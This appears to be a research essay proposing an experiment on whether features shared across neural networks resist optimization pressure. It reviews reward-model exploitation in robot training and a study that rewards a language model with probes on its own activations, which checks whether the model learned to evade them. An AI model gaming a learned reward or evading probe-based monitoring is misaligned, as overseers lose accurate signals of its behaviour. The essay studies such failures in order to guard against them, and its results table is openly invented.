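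Even across nine autoencoders trained on the small model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older type of autoencoder was more stable, and earlier work had reported over 90% overlap for it on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings, so a feature that makes sense to people may well be missing from the next run.

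These figures don't measure what the experimenter wants to know, because both autoencoders read the same network. A feature can fail to recur because the two autoencoders divided the same activations differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that this happens often. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of having a similar one in another run. The average was about 0.75, but most features were near the extremes, with many recurring in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

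The unstable features lay in a region of activation space that did recur. For example, a network may represent a stone's hue as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions. One autoencoder could describe the circle with features for red, green and blue, and another with features for orange, turquoise and purple. No feature would recur, but both autoencoders would have found the same circle. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example in which autoencoders recover the region every time but almost never recover the individual features.

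So the experimenter should train several autoencoders on each network and keep only the features that nearly all of them find. Some of these features will have counterparts in other networks and some won't, and that difference will come from the networks rather than from the training of the autoencoders. She could also train one autoencoder on several networks at once, with a single dictionary that has to reconstruct all their activations. This makes shared features easier to find, but it could also force a match where the networks really differ.

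### What two networks share when they share a feature

Features from two autoencoders trained on the same network can be compared by direction because they share the same coordinates. Different networks have different coordinates, so the experimenter shows both networks the same 100,000 ordinary scenes and computes the correlation between the strengths of two features, one from each network.

She should also test how the matched features affect the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies report how many matched pairs pass such a test, as well as how many have similar directions. In DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Features near the output may therefore be safer to match, though the paper leaves open whether the rise continues or holds for other kinds of training.

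A little algebra shows what a high correlation implies. Suppose two features each have a correlation of ρ with the target, and call the part of a feature that the target doesn't explain its error. If the two errors have a correlation of e, the features have a correlation of

r = ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × e

With ρ at 0.71, the correlation between two features is roughly 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the correlation between their errors. Two features with unrelated errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both track diamonds. To reach 0.7, their errors must have a correlation of 0.4.

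The experiment has to compare features that predict the target equally well on ordinary scenes. Otherwise it would show only that better predictors are better. But once ρ is fixed, a feature can recur more strongly only if its errors do too, so the test depends on what shared errors are like. A believer in natural abstractions could expect them to be reasonable confusions, such as taking moissanite for diamond, which a planner can exploit only by obtaining moissanite. Errors peculiar to one network might be arbitrary patterns of light that are very easy to produce. A sceptic would expect shared errors to be whatever is easiest to learn, like the reward models' bias toward long summaries.

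### Scoring redundancy and mediation

A feature can recur across learners without being a natural latent, so each feature needs separate scores for the two natural latent conditions. The four cameras are the natural choice of parts. To keep the arithmetic simple, the experimenter uses a threshold to make each feature Λ binary.

To test redundancy, she trains a predictor to guess Λ from one camera's picture alone. The predictor's average error in bits on new scenes can't be lower than H(Λ | X₁), so it gives a cautious estimate of redundancy. Mediation is harder to test, because measuring directly how much information the pictures still share once Λ is known would require a model of every pixel.

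A forum essay, *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, supplies a shortcut. Let S be the information that each camera gives about Λ, added up over the cameras, and let T be the total information that the pictures share before anyone knows Λ. If the network computes Λ from the four pictures, the essay's formulas become

sum of the redundancy errors = 4 × H(Λ) − S

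mediation error = T + H(Λ) − S

T is hard to measure, but it is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect how features compare. The table shows the formulas applied to three invented features. Each fires in half of the scenes, so its entropy is 1 bit.

| Feature | Bits from each camera | S | Redundancy errors | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond that every camera sees well | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | T − 2.6 |
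| A glint that each camera sometimes catches | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | T − 0.6 |
| A flicker in one camera's sensor | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | T |

Among features with the same entropy, both errors fall by exactly as much as S rises, so the two scores rank these features in the same order. An experimenter who compares only features that fire equally often therefore can't tell whether redundancy or mediation protects them. She can use S as her one measure of naturalness and measure recurrence separately.

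She can also look for natural latents without starting from any network's features. Wentworth and Lorell call the natural latents described so far deterministic. They also define a stochastic kind, whose value may stay uncertain, but once an observer has seen one part, the other part adds almost no information about it. The stochastic kind is easier to test for. She takes three measured variables and checks whether knowing each one makes the other two nearly independent. If so, any of the three is a stochastic natural latent over the other two.

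Suppose three diamond detectors each give the wrong answer in 1% of scenes, independently, and half of the scenes contain a diamond. Given any one detector's answer, the other two still share 0.041 bits of information. This counts as an error for each of the three detectors, for a total of 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a deterministic latent then also exists, with a total error at most some constant times as large. In 2025 they announced a proof with a constant of 9, but one of its steps was invalid. In 2026 Lorell published a new proof, which he found with help from language models and checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

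The new proof gave a constant of 1,771, which contributors soon lowered to 96. In the example, even 96 guarantees only that the error is below about 12 bits, while a yes-or-no concept contains at most one bit. But if the experimenter uses the first detector's answer as the latent, the total error is 0.14 bits, barely more than the stochastic errors. Numerical tests suggest that the true constant is about 2, so the theorem is a good reason to search data for such triples. Until somebody proves a much smaller constant, the experimenter should calculate the error of each latent she finds instead of relying on the guarantee.

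### Pairs that differ only in being shared

Each comparison uses a shared feature and an unshared one from the same network, so that both are at a disadvantage if the network is easy to fool. The two should also match in several other respects, because unshared features tend to be worse for reasons unrelated to Goodhart's law.

- **Accuracy.** If the scores follow bell curves, the best of 1,000 scenes scores 3.24 standard deviations above average. A feature whose correlation with the target is 0.1 lower therefore gains about 0.32 standard deviations less of the target, even if it has no exploitable errors at all. With only 100 test scenes, luck alone can shift a measured correlation by 0.05, and an unshared feature that seems to match a shared one is more likely to have been lucky. Rendering 100,000 scenes almost removes this problem.
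- **Frequency.** Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were active on 0.44% of words and word fragments and unstable ones on 0.18%. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. Without matching, shared features might win merely because they are commoner and stronger.
- **Strength.** A readout relies first on features with large activations. The experimenter can rescale every feature to the same spread, but this also magnifies the noise in weak ones, so it is better to pair features that were about equally strong to begin with.
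- **Label quality.** The renderer supplies perfect labels, while a real engineer would choose her feature with imperfect ones. The experimenter should repeat the selection with labels that count every moissanite as a diamond. This will favour "looks like diamond" over "diamond", and networks may well share both.

Automatically written explanations also mentioned substrings more often for unstable features (39%) than for stable ones (11%). Pairing by accuracy will remove most such features from the comparison, since a fragment of a word, or its equivalent in a picture, rarely predicts a target well. The unshared features that remain will be unusual, so the results will apply to them and not to unshared features in general. But an engineer would only consider features that predict her target, so these are the ones she cares about.

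### Equal pressure on every feature

The simplest search draws n scenes from an ordinary scene generator and keeps the one with the highest feature value. If no scenes tie, the KL divergence of the selected scenes from ordinary scenes depends only on n, so every feature gets the same budget. With n = 22,000, the divergence is 9 nats.

The experimenter records where the target peaks and where it falls below its starting value. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to this kind of search, the target falls below its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For a feature that peaks late, reaching that point would take more scenes than she could draw. She therefore also needs a second search, which trains the scene generator itself by reinforcement learning and measures its divergence during training. This search can build scenes that the ordinary generator would almost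 never produce, such as a lamp projecting a diamond pattern onto an empty table. The two methods use KL divergence so differently that she should compare features only within each method.

Both searches should change the scene rather than the activations, because attacks on activations rarely transfer between networks. Gupta and colleagues found that larger changes made such attacks stronger but didn't help them transfer, so a search over activations would make any group of networks look safe.

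In *CriticHack*, training a robot on a ground-truth reward raised its success without raising wrong-object failures. Training on either of two learned reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, raised both, with the same task, layout and optimizer. Policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from their starting point in KL divergence as policies whose rewards did not increase these failures. The experiment can therefore use equal KL budgets and still leave room for very different amounts of harm. A control search on the true weight of diamond would show how much of any harm comes from the search itself.

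The other study, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, is closer to the question because its proxy is a single sparse-autoencoder feature in Octo-Base, a model that controls robots. The features tracked the phases of a task and, in a small pilot, were associated with success. At each stage, the researchers generated several short sequences of actions and picked the one with the highest feature reward, which was much higher than the reward of a random choice. The robot succeeded in one of four test episodes with this method, one of four each when they chose sequences at random or by a random feature, and all four when they did not intervene.

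Random features are an excellent control, and the diamond experiment should include them too. But four episodes is a very small sample. A version that sampled actions without the feature reward succeeded in three of four. If two equally good methods had four successes in eight episodes between them, a split of 3–1 or more uneven would happen about half the time. The study gives no reason to expect that such a feature would improve the robot, and it doesn't show whether the features would recur in another network.

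### A language model trained on its own features

The most substantial published run with internal features as the reward comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted a language model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to make fewer false claims. Checking such claims with a web search is slow and expensive, so they used the model's own activations instead:

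1. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false.
2. The researchers trained probes on the activations of the original Gemma to predict those labels. Some of the probes find doubtful claims, and others judge whether a later correction or retraction deals with the problem.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, the model in training had to maintain, retract or correct it.
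4. The reward was the probe's score for the result, multiplied by ratings for being legible and on topic.

After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The trained model on its own accounted for 10 percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections mid-answer, which seems to make the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so about half of the gain involved no optimization against a probe. The probes' rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

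Prasad and colleagues looked for several kinds of exploitation. A model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims, as the summarizers that dropped their numbers did, but the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, about as many as the original's 63.6. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard tests barely changed, except for a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on one test of general knowledge. The probes picked out good corrections just as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, which suggests that the model had not learned to evade them.

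The most important precaution was probably that the probes always read the activations of the frozen original model during training. The model being trained could therefore change its text but not how the frozen model represented that text. In the terms of the diamond experiment, this limits the search to scenes. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, but say more optimization might change that.

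The optimization was indeed mild in one respect. When the researchers selected the best of n corrections from the original model, the success rate was still rising at n = 256, which is at most 4.5 nats of optimization, so we can't tell from this run where these features fail. Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final verdicts, so an error that the probes learned from Gemini would count as a success. The researchers audited many labels by hand to limit this problem.

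The run also doesn't test recurrence across models, because its probes read only one. The setup would suit the comparison well, though. Prasad and colleagues point out that the model whose features supply the reward needn't be the one being trained. One could train matching probes on several unrelated language models and reward Gemma with either a single probe's score or the median score. Checking whether a claim is true would still be harder than weighing diamonds in a simulation.

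### Four kinds of proxy

Earlier cases suggested that a concept's protection depends on how the planner reads it, so the experiment should vary the readout together with the feature. The planner optimizes one of four proxies:

- **Shared feature, one learner.** One network's version of a feature that recurs in the others.
- **Shared feature, several learners.** The median of five networks' versions of that feature.
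- **Unshared feature, one learner.** One network's feature that has no counterpart elsewhere.
- **Unshared features, several learners.** The median of five such features, each from a different network.

The five features in the last of these share no concept except the target they all predict. It will probably be the most accurate proxy on ordinary scenes. If five features each have a correlation of 0.71 with the target and unrelated errors, their mean has a correlation of 0.91. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, as they might for five versions of a shared feature, the mean reaches only 0.74. The median behaves similarly. The experimenter can add random noise to the better panels until all four proxies are equally accurate, and also run the panels without the noise, since an engineer would want the extra accuracy.

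The hypotheses differ in where they expect the target to hold up.

| Hypothesis | Shared, one | Shared, several | Unshared, one | Unshared, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts resist optimization | Holds up | Holds up | Fails early | Fails fairly early |
| Independent channels resist optimization | Fails early | Fails fairly early | Fails early | Holds up |
| Neither does | Fails early | Fails early | Fails early | Fails early |

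The following results are invented. They use the best-of-n curve from the reward-model experiments, with the gain in the target measured in standard deviations. Every proxy has a correlation of 0.71 with the target, so α, the initial rate of gain, is about 1 for all of them. The proxies differ only in β, the rate at which optimization does damage.

| Proxy | β | Highest gain in the target | KL at the peak (nats) | KL at the fall below the start (nats) | Gain at 9 nats |
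|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, one | 0.32 | 0.78 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 0.12 |
| Shared, several | 0.28 | 0.89 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 0.48 |
| Unshared, one | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 6.3 | −0.60 |
| Unshared, several | 0.20 | 1.25 | 6.3 | 25 | 1.20 |

At 9 nats, shared features are 0.72 ahead of model-specific features with a single network and 0.72 behind with several. Averaging the two readouts would suggest that sharing makes no difference, which is more misleading than either result alone. With numbers like these, sharing gives some protection when an engineer has only one network, but independent errors give much more when she has several.

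### How many pairs, and what would change minds

The number of pairs limits the experiment, and rendering more scenes per pair won't make up for having few. Suppose the gap between the shared and the unshared feature at 9 nats varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, and the experimenter wants to detect an average gap of 0.5. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, she needs

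(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 / 0.5)² ≈ 31.4

or 32 independent pairs. To find out whether the gap changes between one learner and several, she has to compare two gaps, which takes about twice as many.

Pairs that concern the same target aren't independent, so a thousand runs on diamond alone would mostly provide evidence about diamond. If she uses eight targets, such as diamond, gold and water, and the pairs for one target have a correlation of 0.5, then even an unlimited number of pairs would provide only as much information as 16 independent pairs. She would need at least 17 targets, or more than 20 with two or three pairs for each.

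The clearest evidence against natural abstractions would be shared features that fail at the same KL divergence as their unshared partners, or sooner, when the sharing extends to networks with different designs and training scenes. Defenders could fairly reply that a shared feature needn't be a natural latent, as the bluish lamp shows, so the experimenter has to calculate S before the search. If shared features with a high S fail as early as the others, that reply no longer works. If only those with a low S fail that early, the theory has predicted correctly, and engineers should select on S and rely less on agreement between networks.

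Sceptics should change their minds if shared features outlast their unshared partners by a clear margin with a single learner, under both kinds of search, and if the margin grows with S. An advantage under best-of-n alone would be weaker evidence, because that search can only choose among scenes that the generator already produces. Sceptics could object that the unshared features were mostly poor ones that happened to match on ordinary scenes. The random features and the planted lamp help answer this. If the search can't exploit the lamp, it is too weak to show that anything else is safe.

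A positive result might not extend to goals such as health and honesty. The weight of diamond on a table has an exact value in every scene, and the planner can't change what "diamond" means. Health and honesty lack these properties, and the properties that make a target computable may also make it unusually easy for networks to learn. The experimenter could test this by adding vaguer targets, such as how tidy the table is, and scoring them with a fixed formula. If the advantage of shared features shrinks as the targets get vaguer, engineers shouldn't count on it for the goals that people most want to give AI systems.
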